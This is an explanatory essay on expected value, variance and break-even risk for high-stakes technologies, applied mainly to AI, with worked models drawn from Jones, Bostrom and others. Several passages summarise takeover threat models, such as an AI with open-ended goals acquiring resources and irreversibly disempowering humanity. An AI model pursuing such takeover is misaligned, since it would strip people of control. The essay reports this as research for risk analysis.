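# Expected value under very high variance: why a high-stakes technology can average out to almost nothing

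## Expected value and the choice whether to use a dangerous technology

To calculate the expected value of a choice, we assign each possible outcome a number for how good or bad it is, multiply that number by the outcome's probability, and add up the products. The standard rule in decision theory, the study of rational choice, is to take the option with the highest expected value.

For many choices, expected value is a fair guide to what will happen, but it is a poor guide for a technology that could bring either an enormous gain or an enormous loss. The two can offset each other and leave an expected value close to zero, even though almost no possible outcome is close to zero. Several recent models of the problem concern artificial intelligence (AI), but the arithmetic is the same for any technology with very large possible gains and losses.

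### The options and the baseline

In its simplest form, the decision is whether to use the technology or never use it. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks under what conditions society should continue or stop the rapid progress of AI. He points out that the good and bad possibilities are correlated. AI seems most likely to threaten human survival in the same world where it raises living standards enormously, since a weak AI would do neither.

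*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) starts with the choice between launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) immediately and never launching it, then adds the option of waiting while safety research lowers the danger. The drawback of waiting is that people go on dying of ordinary causes in the meantime.

The expected value of using a dangerous technology depends on the baseline, which is what happens if nobody uses it. Bostrom argues that the baseline is not safe, because about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and humanity faces other threats to its survival besides AI. He therefore compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, rather than to Russian roulette, which a healthy person can decline and stay healthy. Bostrom uses the comparison to argue that even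 a high risk is often worth accepting. That conclusion needs many more assumptions, but the point about the baseline doesn't depend on it. This section gives the baseline a value of zero and measures everything else from there. The gain (G) is how much better than the baseline a success would be, and the loss (L) is how much worse than the baseline a catastrophe would be. An outcome worth zero may still include as much illness and death as the world would have had without the technology.

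### Outcomes, probabilities and utilities

An outcome is a way things could turn out, described fully enough to include whatever the decision maker cares about. Its probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely it is. We can estimate probabilities for a roulette wheel by counting past results, but a technology that does not exist yet has no results to count. The probability therefore has to be a degree of belief, meaning how confident someone is, or how confident they should be given the evidence.

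Utility measures how good outcomes are, on a scale where equal steps matter equally to the decision maker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying it is a nuisance but keeps the walker dry in any weather, for a utility of 5. Without it, the walker gets 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry. The expected utility of leaving it at home is therefore 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than the 5 from carrying it. Relative to carrying the umbrella, leaving it is a gamble that gains 5 with probability 0.4 and loses 5 with probability 0.6, for an expected value of −1.

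Suppose the utilities are instead 4 with the umbrella, 2 for a soaking and 8 for a dry walk with free hands. The order from best to worst is unchanged, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the better choice is to leave it. A ranking of outcomes is therefore not enough to make the choice, because the calculation also depends on how much better one outcome is than another.

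In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed a way to measure how far apart outcomes are in value to a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates it with a traveller who likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok better and Cardiff best. The traveller is asked what chance of Cardiff would make a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as attractive as a certain trip to Bangkok. If the answer is three quarters, Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The same method works with human extinction at the bottom, a successful technology at the top and the baseline of carrying on without the technology in between. Even if two people agreed about every fact, one might want a 99% chance of success before the gamble was as good as the baseline and the other might settle for 60%, because they value the outcomes differently.

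Utility differs from money because the value of additional money depends on how much a person already has. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli considered a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. A rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for it, but a pauper cannot.

The utility scale also has no natural zero or unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit give different numbers to the same temperature. Jones, for instance, assigns zero to death, so the world without AI has positive utility and the gamble's expected utility has to exceed that. Calling an expected value "near zero" is therefore meaningless until someone has fixed the zero and explained what "near" is relative to. If the baseline is set at zero, it makes sense to compare the expected value with the sizes of G and L. A choice that affects everyone requires a further assumption, because utilities that come from one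 person's preferences cannot simply be added to another's. Jones assumes that every member of the population has the same utility function and multiplies by the number of people.

### One average, three lotteries

Three lotteries have prizes measured in utility. In the first, nothing happens. The second is a fair coin flip for plus or minus 1, and the third is a fair coin flip for plus or minus 1,000. All three have an expected value of zero.

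Telling them apart requires a measure of spread. The usual measure is variance, the probability-weighted average of each outcome's squared distance from the expected value. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it is in the same units as the outcomes.

| Lottery | Expected value | Variance | Standard deviation | Chance that the result is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
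| Coin flip, plus or minus 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Coin flip, plus or minus 1,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0% |

In both coin flips, the expected value is a result that cannot occur, just as a ring's centre of gravity lies in its empty middle.

Distributions with the same standard deviation can have different shapes. A bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1,000 has the same average and variance as the large coin flip, but it has about an 8% chance of landing within 100 of zero, while the coin flip has none. The coin flip is an extreme case of a two-peaked (or bimodal) distribution, which has most of its probability in two separate groups of outcomes and little between them. Years of life after a very dangerous operation might follow this pattern, with one group of patients who die during surgery, another who recover and live for decades, and few in between.

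Forecasts about AI can have a similar shape, with outcomes clustered at two extremes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by the economists Growiec and Prettner, describes "AI doom" and a "post-scarcity" future as possible outcomes, and finds that many plausible scenarios lead to doom and fewer to post-scarcity. The two extremes therefore need not be equally likely. Outcomes in between may also be possible, since Growiec and Prettner warn that large parts of the population could do badly even if AI gives priority to human well-being in general.

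A heavy-tailed distribution is one in which extreme outcomes are likely enough to dominate the average. Its graph has a single hump and a long, thin tail that falls towards zero very slowly. Wealth is a familiar example. If 999 households own $100,000 each and one owns $1 billion, the average is about $1.1 million, eleven times what nearly every household has. A sample that missed the richest household would put the average at only $100,000. For some heavy-tailed distributions, the average does not exist.

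### Why anyone should maximise an average

Why should the expected value guide a decision if it may be a result that never happens? One answer is that, by the law of large numbers, someone who takes the same gamble many times, with each round independent of the others, will very probably get an average result per round close to the expected value. This is why an insurer can tolerate uncertainty about whether any one house will burn.

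The argument covers less than it seems to. Over a long run, only the average per round settles down. After 10,000 coin flips that each win or lose 1,000, the average per flip is typically within about 8 of zero, while the total is typically some 80,000 away from it. The rounds must also be independent, and even then the law of large numbers makes it only highly probable that the average will be close to the expected value. More seriously, many important choices come only once or a handful of times. People do not choose a career thousands of times, and humanity could not try again after going extinct.

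The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a justification in 1944 that does without repetition. They began with a person's preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is any list of prizes with a probability attached to each, and asked what those preferences would have to be like for the person to count as maximising expected utility. Four conditions, or axioms, turn out to be enough:

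- Completeness: given any two options, the person prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between a worse option A and a better option C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when both come with the same chance of getting some third thing instead.

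The usual defence of transitivity is that a person who breaks it can lose money for nothing. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will pay a little to swap A for B, B for C and C for A, ending up with the original item and less money. Independence is the idea that only the differences between two options should matter. A person who prefers tea to coffee should therefore also prefer an even chance of tea or water to an even chance of coffee or water.

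Continuity matters most for catastrophes. It implies that, however terrible an outcome is, a small enough chance of it could be worth taking for some improvement. Many people say they would not risk their lives for $10 at any odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds that the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a tiny chance of being killed by a car.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility scale on which that person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The scale is fixed except for its zero and its unit. The proof doesn't assume that the choice is repeated, so the result applies to a choice that someone makes only once.

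The theorem is about consistency and does not oblige anyone to accept a coin flip for a thousand dollars or a thousand lives. A consistent person may refuse, and the refusal is then part of the evidence that a thousand lives lost count for more in that person's utilities than a thousand lives saved. When the prizes are measured in utilities, however, they already reflect that caution. Someone who obeys the axioms is therefore indifferent between all three lotteries in the table, and the huge variance of the last one is no further reason to avoid it.

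The lotteries in the theorem also have known probabilities, as casino games do. Economists call this choice under risk, and distinguish it from choice under uncertainty, where the decision maker has to supply the probabilities. A mountaineer judging the weather before a summit attempt faces uncertainty even if she has good statistics, because she must still decide how far they apply to that day. Leonard Savage extended the approach to such cases in 1954 by showing that preferences which meet a longer list of axioms determine both a utility scale and a set of probabilities. But his proof requires some peculiar options. Luce and Suppes objected, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that there would have to be an act that brings total bliss to everyone even if a meteor wipes out the human race.

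Philosophers still dispute the axioms of expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), which covers rival theories, lists infinite value, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion as the main problems.

### What "near zero" can mean

Someone who reports that a technology's expected value is near zero may mean that large possible gains and losses cancel out, that nothing much will happen, or that nobody knows. The large coin flip is an example of the first, and a slightly different flavour of toothpaste is an example of the second. Even if these two have exactly the same expected value, the decision maker can stop paying attention only to the toothpaste.

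Small everyday acts can also have large possible effects, good and bad, that offset each other in expected value. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves considers a passer-by who stops to help an old lady across the road. The pause shifts many other people's movements by a few seconds, which changes which children they conceive, and the consequences of those different lives last for millennia. Greaves argues that these remote effects almost certainly don't actually cancel out. If each is an independent step up or down of equal size, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of their number. But the passer-by has no more reason to expect a given remote effect from helping than from walking on. The two possibilities therefore get equal probability, and the remote effects add exactly zero to the difference in expected value. Greaves uses this to defend helping the old lady on the basis of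 the foreseeable effects.

This reasoning infers an expected value of zero from ignorance, which works only when the ignorance is symmetrical. Greaves holds that other, "complex" cases lack this symmetry. In those cases, "nobody knows" describes the evidence but doesn't imply any particular expected value.

Not knowing what a technology will do is no reason to expect that it will do little. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, uses the name "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the argument that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Cowen had argued that nobody could foresee the results of fire or the printing press, that going ahead with fire was still right, and that society should likewise go ahead with AI. The reply offers the example of a starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, where having no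 idea what it was going to do wouldn't reassure anyone.

The reply also proposes that a person who is totally uncertain whether a statement is true should give it a probability of 50%. Even then, the expected value is zero only if the gain and the loss are the same size. If the loss is ten times the gain G, the expected value is 0.5 × G − 0.5 × 10G = −4.5G.

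## How a large gain and a large loss average to almost nothing

The simplest model of a dangerous technology allows only two outcomes. With probability p the technology causes a catastrophe and brings the loss L. Otherwise, with probability 1 − p, it succeeds and brings the gain G. The expected value (EV) is then

EV = (1 − p)G − pL

which is the same as G − p(G + L). With no risk at all, the expected value equals the whole gain G. As the risk rises, the expected value falls in a straight line until it reaches −L at p = 1. The line crosses zero once, at the break-even risk:

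p* = G/(G + L)

Using the technology has a higher expected value than the baseline when p is below p*, and a lower one when p is above it. The formula is easier to use if we measure the risk from p*:

EV = (p* − p)(G + L)

Each additional percentage point of risk lowers the expected value by (G + L)/100, because it adds a 1% chance of losing L and removes a 1% chance of gaining G. In the umbrella example, leaving the umbrella at home gains 5 if it stays dry and loses 5 if it rains, so the break-even risk of rain is 50%. The actual risk of 60% is ten points higher, and each point lowers the expected value by 0.1, so the expected value is −1.

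### A gain of 100 and a loss of 900

Suppose that success is worth 100 and the catastrophe, here human extinction, is worth −900. These numbers are only illustrative, since real ones depend on how people value wealth, longer lives and future generations. The break-even risk is 100/(100 + 900), or 10%. If the actual risk is also 10%, the expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 900 = 0. The gain and loss cancel because the loss is nine times as large but a ninth as likely.

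With two outcomes, the standard deviation is (G + L) × √(p(1 − p)), which here is 1,000 × 0.3 = 300. The result will be +100 with 90% probability or −900 with 10% probability, so it will always be at least 100 away from the average.

| Risk of catastrophe (p) | Expected value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | +80 | 140 |
| 9% | +10 | 286 |
| 10% | 0 | 300 |
| 11% | −10 | 313 |
| 30% | −200 | 458 |
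| 50% | −400 | 500 |

An adviser who puts the risk at 9% should recommend the technology, and one who puts it at 11% should recommend against it. Evidence about an untried technology is unlikely to distinguish between those two estimates. Advisers who put the risk at 2% and 30% also disagree about whether the expected value is positive, but neither thinks it is near zero.

### How close the risk must be to break-even

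High stakes alone do not bring a technology's expected value close to zero. In the table, the standard deviation is greatest at a risk of 50%, where the expected value is −400. For any G and L, the variance peaks at a risk of 50%, but the expected value is zero at p*, which equals 50% only when the gain and the loss are equal.

Higher stakes push the expected value further from zero unless p equals p* exactly. If both G and L become ten times as large, the break-even risk remains 10%, but the expected value at a 9% risk rises from +10 to +100.

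Each percentage point of risk changes the expected value by (G + L)/100, so the expected value is within 1% of G + L only when p is within one point of p*. This band is two points wide whatever the values of G and L, except where it runs into 0% or 100%. In the example, it runs from 9% to 11%. If the expected value must instead be within 1% of the gain, the band narrows to between 9.9% and 10.1%. For comparison, *The Economics of p(doom)* collects experts' guesses about the probability of extinction, which range from 0% to almost 100%.

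The test needs care when the gain and the loss differ greatly in size. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 999, the break-even risk is 0.1%. A risk of 1% gives an expected value of −9, which is tiny compared with G + L but nine times the size of the possible gain.

There is no general reason for p to fall inside the band. The risk p depends on how the technology works and how carefully people use it, while the break-even risk p* depends on how much people value the outcomes, including those for future generations. A better safety technique, for example, lowers p without changing p*.

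Policy could push p toward p*, though. If a regulator allowed any project with a risk below p*, and safety work was expensive, developers would have a reason to cut safety until they reached the limit. The expected value would then be near zero because the rule had let them add risk until it offset the benefit. Without some such mechanism, p would be close to p* only by coincidence, so a claim that the expected value is near zero needs evidence about both.

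### Whether ignorance makes good and bad cancel

A symmetry argument would avoid the need for that evidence. The argument is that if we know nothing about what a technology will do, every good possibility has a bad one of the same size and probability, so they cancel. In the two-outcome model, this means setting p at 50% and G equal to L. The reasoning works for the passer-by in Greaves because any remote effect of stopping to help could just as easily have followed from walking on.

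In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, treating every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. But he doesn't conclude that AI's expected value is zero, because he expects the good to outweigh the bad considerably.

Cowen also thinks that the stable conditions most living Americans grew up in are ending anyway, so refusing AI would not preserve them. In the model, this would lower the baseline. If the world without the technology is 50 worse than we had assumed, success becomes a gain of 150 and extinction a loss of 850, and the break-even risk rises from 10% to 15%. This is a reason to accept more risk, but neither it nor agnosticism gives us an estimate of what the risk is.

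People who don't know what will happen can still estimate a probability by counting scenarios. The reply to Cowen in Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an approaching alien starship. The aliens might want to study us, buy uranium from us, convert us to their religion or colonise Venus, and if the list is long enough, the chance that they kill everybody looks like one in a hundred. But the endings are neither equally likely nor equally specific, and an author could halve the estimate by thinking of another hundred.

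In the running example, someone who lists only success and catastrophe and treats them as equally likely gets a 50% risk of catastrophe and an expected value of −400. If they split success into nine versions, catastrophe becomes one of ten equally likely possibilities, and the expected value rises to zero. With ninety-nine versions of success, the risk falls to 1% and the expected value rises to +90, although the technology hasn't changed. Greaves describes the same difficulty with a book of unknown colour. The probability that the book is red seems to be one half if the options are "red" and "not red", but 1/n if the options are the n possible colours.

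History doesn't give a more definite answer, because the estimate depends on which cases we pick. Astral Codex Ten points out that about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture have failed to kill humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. But in roughly a dozen cases a more intelligent species descended from an earlier one, and according to the reply, the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, which suggests a risk near 100%. Choosing between these comparisons requires an argument about AI, which the appeal to ignorance was supposed to make unnecessary.

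More fundamentally, we are not equally ignorant about both sides. The case for a large gain from AI rests on economics. If machines can do all the work that people do, output can grow as fast as people can build machines. The case for a large loss rests on claims about goals and control, for instance that an AI with the wrong aims would compete with people for energy, and that nobody would get a second attempt at correcting it. For the two cases to be symmetric, we would need an equally good reason to expect extinction from *not* building AI. Some such reasons exist, since AI might help against other threats to survival. But they depend on separate evidence about pathogens and nuclear weapons, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were equally strong. AI is therefore one of the "complex" cases, for which Greaves rejects equal weighting.

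The one legitimate effect of ignorance is to make extreme estimates harder to defend. A reader commenting on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* observed that radical uncertainty about AI's safety should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. In the example, lowering a pessimist's risk estimate from 90% to 50% changes the expected value from −800 to −400, and raising an optimist's from 2% to 20% changes it from +80 to −100. Both risk estimates are now more moderate, but neither gives an expected value close to zero.

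### Whether the outcomes fall into two groups

The calculation so far assumes that the technology either succeeds completely or ends in extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives reasons why very powerful AI might come close to having only these two outcomes. Growiec and Prettner consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, and expect it to take over important decisions. Companies that insist on slow human decision makers would lose to those that don't, and an AI with almost any open-ended goal would have a reason to acquire resources. They treat the takeover as irreversible because AI capabilities would grow so much faster than human ones. They also expect one system to come to dominate the others, after which nearly everything depends on that system's goals. The result is abundance if those goals fit human flourishing and stay open to correction, and otherwise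 extinction or a permanent loss of human power.

Yet the same paper's tree of possible outcomes has two further branches. AI of this kind may not arrive within the period in question, which leaves "more of the same", or it may arrive without taking over, which brings faster growth but no explosion. The two peaks, doom and abundance, appear only if it takes over. Suppose, for illustration, that every fork in the tree has even odds: whether such AI arrives, whether it takes over, whether its goals are wrong from the start, and whether initially good goals later go wrong beyond correction. Doom then has a probability of 18.75%, abundance 6.25%, and the other two branches together 75%.

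*Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, describes a wider set of possibilities. In "AI-Fizzle", progress stalls and AI disappoints much as nuclear power did. In "Futurama" and "AI-Dystopia", AI brings change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. It remains a tool and reduces poverty in Futurama, but in AI-Dystopia it brings mass surveillance and job losses and enriches a tiny elite. Only "Singularia" and "Paperclipalypse" are as extreme as the outcomes in the two-outcome model. In both, AI becomes something like an alien civilisation, which treats people with godlike benevolence in Singularia and wipes them out in Paperclipalypse.

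Aaronson and Barak assign no probabilities to their five worlds, so the fact that three of them lie between the extremes doesn't give the middle a probability of 60%. They chose the scenarios as extreme cases and say that the future could be a mixture or shift from one world to another. One reader commented under their post that part of the AI safety community worries about whether we get Futurama or Dystopia, and another part about whether we get Singularia or Paperclipalypse, which would explain why they agree on so little. If so, much of the dispute about the shape of the distribution is about whether people will keep control of AI.

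The author of the personal essay *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution of future value* thinks that the future will look more like the present, as a compromise between many parties. The essay's reasons mostly concern how AI will develop:

- Progress towards AI that could permanently disempower humanity will probably be gradual, and weaker systems will already have changed the world, on balance making it more resilient.
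- Abilities are uneven, so a system could be a superhuman mathematician without being superhuman at everything else.
- People will find it easier to trade with AIs than pessimists suppose.
- Giving AI acceptable goals may be fairly easy, but humanity is unlikely to use it to pursue the most ambitious moral ideals.

The last point makes both disaster and perfection less likely. The essay lists expectations with hand-drawn curves and contains no numbers or data. Still, it identifies the disagreement with Growiec and Prettner well. They expect a fast system to overwhelm its rivals, and if it doesn't, their case for two peaks becomes much weaker.

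Even a permanent loss or transfer of control might not produce two peaks. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, examines the view, which it calls "Dichotomy", that the future will almost certainly be worth either close to nothing or some specific, very large amount, and that no action can make it worth anything else. The low peak is near zero because the scale measures how much difference intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe, and a civilisation that soon disappears makes hardly any. An outcome near zero can still be a large loss relative to the baseline. If extinction is worth 0 on that scale, the baseline 900 and success 1,000, the gain is again 100 and the loss 900.

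One argument for Dichotomy, which the paper traces to Bostrom, is that good societies improve until they are nearly ideal. Just as a planet either captures a passing object or doesn't, a civilisation that reached 1% of the possible value might inevitably reach 90%. The paper's counterexample is an immortal dictator, who might learn what is morally right and not care, or might avoid learning it for fear of a change of heart. The dictator's society could end up almost anywhere between terrible and excellent.

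Alternatively, value may have a ceiling. A hundred billion people leading free and wonderfully happy lives might already be nearly as good as any future could be. Most civilisations that survive would then come close to the ceiling. But a matching floor is implausible, according to the paper, because a hellish future with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Bad futures would therefore vary widely in value instead of clustering near a lower limit.

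The remaining argument is that the best use of resources might be over a thousand times better than almost any other likely use, so any future without it would be nearly worthless by comparison. *Beyond Existential Risk* takes no position on this but notes that different groups might divide the resources of space between them. If one group controlled 40% of those resources and used them in the best possible way, the future would have at least 40% of its possible value, which is outside both the peak near zero and the peak near the maximum.

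This also shows why knowing that a future will be permanent is little help in judging how good it will be. According to the paper, it is at least as likely that institutions, values or shares of resources will become fixed this century as that extinction will occur. AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and the groups that first settled distant star systems might be able to hold them against any attacker. But many different constitutions and divisions of territory could last in this way, and the resulting future could be excellent, mediocre or awful.

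### Adding a middle outcome

The simplest way to allow for middling futures is to add an outcome with the same value as the baseline, which is zero. Call its probability m, and let p now stand for the risk of catastrophe *if* the result is extreme. The expected value becomes

EV = (1 − m)[(1 − p)G − pL]

The expression in square brackets is the old expected value. Multiplying it by 1 − m brings it closer to zero but can't change its sign, so the break-even value of p is still G/(G + L). With m at 50%, the +10 in the running example becomes +5 and the −200 becomes −100. At break-even, the expected value stays at zero, while the variance halves from 90,000 to 45,000 and the standard deviation falls from 300 to about 212.

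Adding an outcome at zero also reduces the variance when the old average isn't at break-even, unless that average is more than one standard deviation from zero, in which case the variance may increase. In the example, this can happen only at risks below about 0.8% or above about 59%.

The sign stays the same because the middle outcome takes probability from success and catastrophe in equal proportion. This assumption matters when we use other people's estimates, because a quoted probability of extinction usually refers to the overall risk. Suppose the overall risk stays at 10% and a 50% chance of the middle outcome comes entirely out of the chance of success. The probability of success is then 40%, and the expected value is 0.4 × 100 − 0.1 × 900 = −50. To break even, success has to be nine times as likely as catastrophe, but here it is only four times as likely. Someone who doubts both the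 danger and the benefits of a technology therefore can't assume that the two doubts cancel out.

Middling futures may also be better or worse than the baseline. If their average value is M, they add m × M to the expected value. This is a small correction when p is far from p*, but at break-even the extreme outcomes cancel, so the sign of the expected value depends only on M. If m is 50%, an M of +10 then makes the expected value +5, and an M of −10 makes it −5. People may disagree about M even if they agree on every fact. Aaronson and Barak say that the same future could be Futurama to some people and AI-Dystopia to others.

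The shape of the distribution also affects which improvements are worth pursuing. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *How binary is longterm value* notes that reducing the chance of the worst outcomes is especially useful if value is roughly binary, whereas improving the course of the future makes more sense if value is spread evenly. The two aims can conflict. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but would also make civilisation permanently 5% less valuable. If survival without that government is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it.

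## How the break-even risk depends on what the outcomes are worth

The gain of 100 and the loss of 900 in the running example were illustrative. To calculate a break-even risk that could guide a real decision, we need to value a much richer world and a world with nobody in it on the same scale. Jones builds such a scale from the figures economists use for the value of a life. His 2023 working paper contains two models, and a journal version, *The AI Dilemma*, followed in 2024. The models show which inputs matter most, but he does not claim that they settle whether to stop AI, because nobody can measure some of the inputs precisely.

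### A yearly risk in return for faster growth

In the simpler model, AI raises consumption per person by 10% for each year it runs, compared with the 2% a year the United States has averaged over the past 150 years. Each year also carries a probability δ of human extinction. Society chooses how many years to run the AI. To keep the calculation short, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that the survivors then consume the same amount forever.

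Suppose one more year of the technology would raise consumption by 10% in every later year of life, but with a probability δ of losing those years altogether. To compare the two, Jones values life in terms of consumption, using the usual American figure of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old who might live another 40 years. That makes a year of life worth about $250,000, or roughly six years of consumption at about $40,000 per person per year.

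Let v(c) stand for this ratio when consumption per person is c, and g for the growth rate of 10%. One more year is worth the risk as long as δ × v(c) is less than g, so the best moment to stop is when

v(c) = g/δ

Population size and the length of the future do not appear in the rule, because they multiply the benefit and the loss equally.

If the yearly risk δ is 1%, the expected loss in the first year is 1% of six years of consumption, or 0.06 years, and the gain is 0.10 years. If δ is 2%, the expected loss is 0.12 years, which is more than the gain, so society should not start. The break-even risk is 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year.

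Once society starts using the technology, it should eventually stop, because life becomes more valuable as people get richer. They have more to lose, and an additional dollar means less to them. When society should stop depends on the shape of the utility function. Jones begins with logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, whether from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $1 million to $2 million. With this function, v rises by only 0.1 for each year of 10% growth. At δ = 1%, v has to climb from 6 to 10 to reach the stopping point, which takes 40 years. By then consumption is 55 times as high and the chance of having survived is 67%, so a planner (an imagined decision maker who maximises everyone's expected utility) would accept a one-in-three risk of extinction.

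The recommended time falls quickly but smoothly from 40 years at a yearly risk of 1% to zero at 2%. It is just under seven years at 1.5%, with a total risk of about 10%, and two and a half years at 1.6%, with a total risk of about 4%. The recommendation is this sensitive because v climbs so slowly that even a small initial surplus of benefit over cost takes decades of growth to use up. The rule also has the perverse effect that a safer technology leads to more danger overall. At a yearly risk of 0.5%, the planner would run AI for 140 years and accept a total risk of 50%.

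The 40-year plan is on average only slightly better than doing nothing. If death is worth zero, a year of life under logarithmic utility is worth 6 at today's consumption and 10 at 55 times that level. Surviving the plan thus gains 4 and dying loses 6, so the break-even risk is 40%. The actual risk is 33%, which gives an expected gain of 0.7 over doing nothing, with a standard deviation of 4.7.

### Bounded and unbounded utility

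Economists measure how fast additional consumption loses its value with a number called the coefficient of relative risk aversion, written γ. When consumption rises by 1%, the value of one more dollar falls by about γ%. Logarithmic utility is the case γ = 1. (In these models γ describes only the curve of the utility function, and a dislike of risk over and above that curve is a separate matter.)

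The table gives the utility of one year of life under Jones's formulas. Death is worth zero, and in every column a year of life today is worth 6.

| Consumption (today = 1) | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6.69 | 6.50 | 6.38 |
| 5 | 7.61 | 6.80 | 6.48 |
| 55 | 10.01 | 6.98 | 6.50 |
| Infinite | No limit | 7.00 | 6.50 |

Utility is unbounded when γ = 1, so enough consumption can make up for almost any risk, but it has a ceiling when γ is above 1. At γ = 2, Americans already have six sevenths of the maximum utility that consumption could give them, and doubling their consumption would close half of the remaining gap. At a yearly risk of 1%, the planner would then run AI for only four and a half years, raising consumption by 57% at a total risk of 4%. At γ = 3, the planner would run it for only about two and a half years, at a total risk of 2%.

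Jones prefers values above 1, partly because if γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction, which he finds unappealing. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner also prefer values above 1, and cite estimates from people's economic behaviour, most of which fall there. But they warn that a person's wish to even out consumption over a lifetime may be a poor guide to how much risk of extinction humanity should accept. Nobody has observed how people value 55 times today's American consumption, so the ceiling is an extrapolation from much smaller changes.

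### One decision with one immediate risk

Jones's richer model is closer to the two-outcome gamble. Society decides once whether to adopt AI. If it does, everybody dies immediately with probability δ, and otherwise consumption grows at 10% a year forever. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. The planner adds up the utility of everyone alive in each year. Impatience, births and deaths together make each year count about 2% less than the one before.

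With γ = 2, the future is worth 325 without AI and 341.7 with successful AI, measured in years of today's consumption per person. The gain is 16.7 and the loss is 325, so the break-even risk is 16.7/341.7, or 4.9%. The break-even risk falls to 1.9% with γ = 3 and rises to 35% with γ = 1.01, where utility is almost logarithmic.

If AI brings infinite consumption on the first day, the cutoff for γ = 1.01 rises from 35% to 93%, because the utility ceiling at that γ is far above today's utility. At γ = 2, the cutoff rises only from 4.9% to about 7%. If consumption would otherwise have stayed at today's level forever, infinite consumption would raise the utility of each year of life from 6 to its ceiling of 7. A gain of 1 against a loss of 6 gives a break-even risk of one seventh, or 14%. But after discounting, ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver half of that gain anyway, which halves the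 cutoff to about 7%.

### Longer lives

Unlike consumption, the length of life has no ceiling in this model, so Jones also considers an AI that halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The break-even risks are then far higher, except where they were already close to 100%.

| | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
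|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Most of the increase comes from longer lives. If AI halved mortality and left growth at 2%, the formula for γ = 2 would still give a cutoff of 26%. More consumption can add at most 1 to the value of a year already worth 6, while an additional year of life adds 6 or 7. In Jones's words, lower mortality and extinction are "in the same units". Bostrom focuses on people alive today and considers much greater extensions of life. In one case, he finds a break-even risk of about 97%.

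Jones assumes that mortality without AI stays at 1% for ever. If ordinary medicine would instead have halved it 50 years later, AI would only bring the longer lives sooner, and the cutoff for γ = 2 and 10% growth would fall from 29% to about 20%.

### Caring more about the future

Jones finds that a planner who gives more weight to later years should accept less risk of extinction, but only if AI does not change mortality. He lowers the discounting so that, without AI, each year counts 0.55% less than the one before instead of 2% less. For infinite consumption with γ = 2, the cutoff then drops from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as the discounting disappears. AI's advantage lies mainly in the early decades, since ordinary growth would eventually bring everyone close to the ceiling. Extinction would eliminate the entire future, including the later years that a patient planner weights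 much more heavily.

If AI also halves mortality, patience has the opposite effect, and the cutoff rises from 30% to 91%. The model includes deaths in its discount rate, because when fewer people die each year, more are alive to benefit later. With AI, each year counts only 0.05% less than the one before, so the successful future is worth about eleven times as much as the baseline.

The birth rate per person is constant in this calculation, so lower mortality permanently speeds up population growth. To test whether the result depends on that, Jones considers a world with a fixed number of births each year. Doubling the length of life then doubles the population, and a planner who doesn't discount the future at all would accept a risk of up to 50%.

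The assumption that the baseline is permanent matters even more here than before. If ordinary medicine would have halved mortality 50 years later, the 91% would fall to about 22%. The high tolerance of risk therefore comes less from patience than from the assumption that nobody would ever achieve the same medical progress without AI.

### Where the scale puts death

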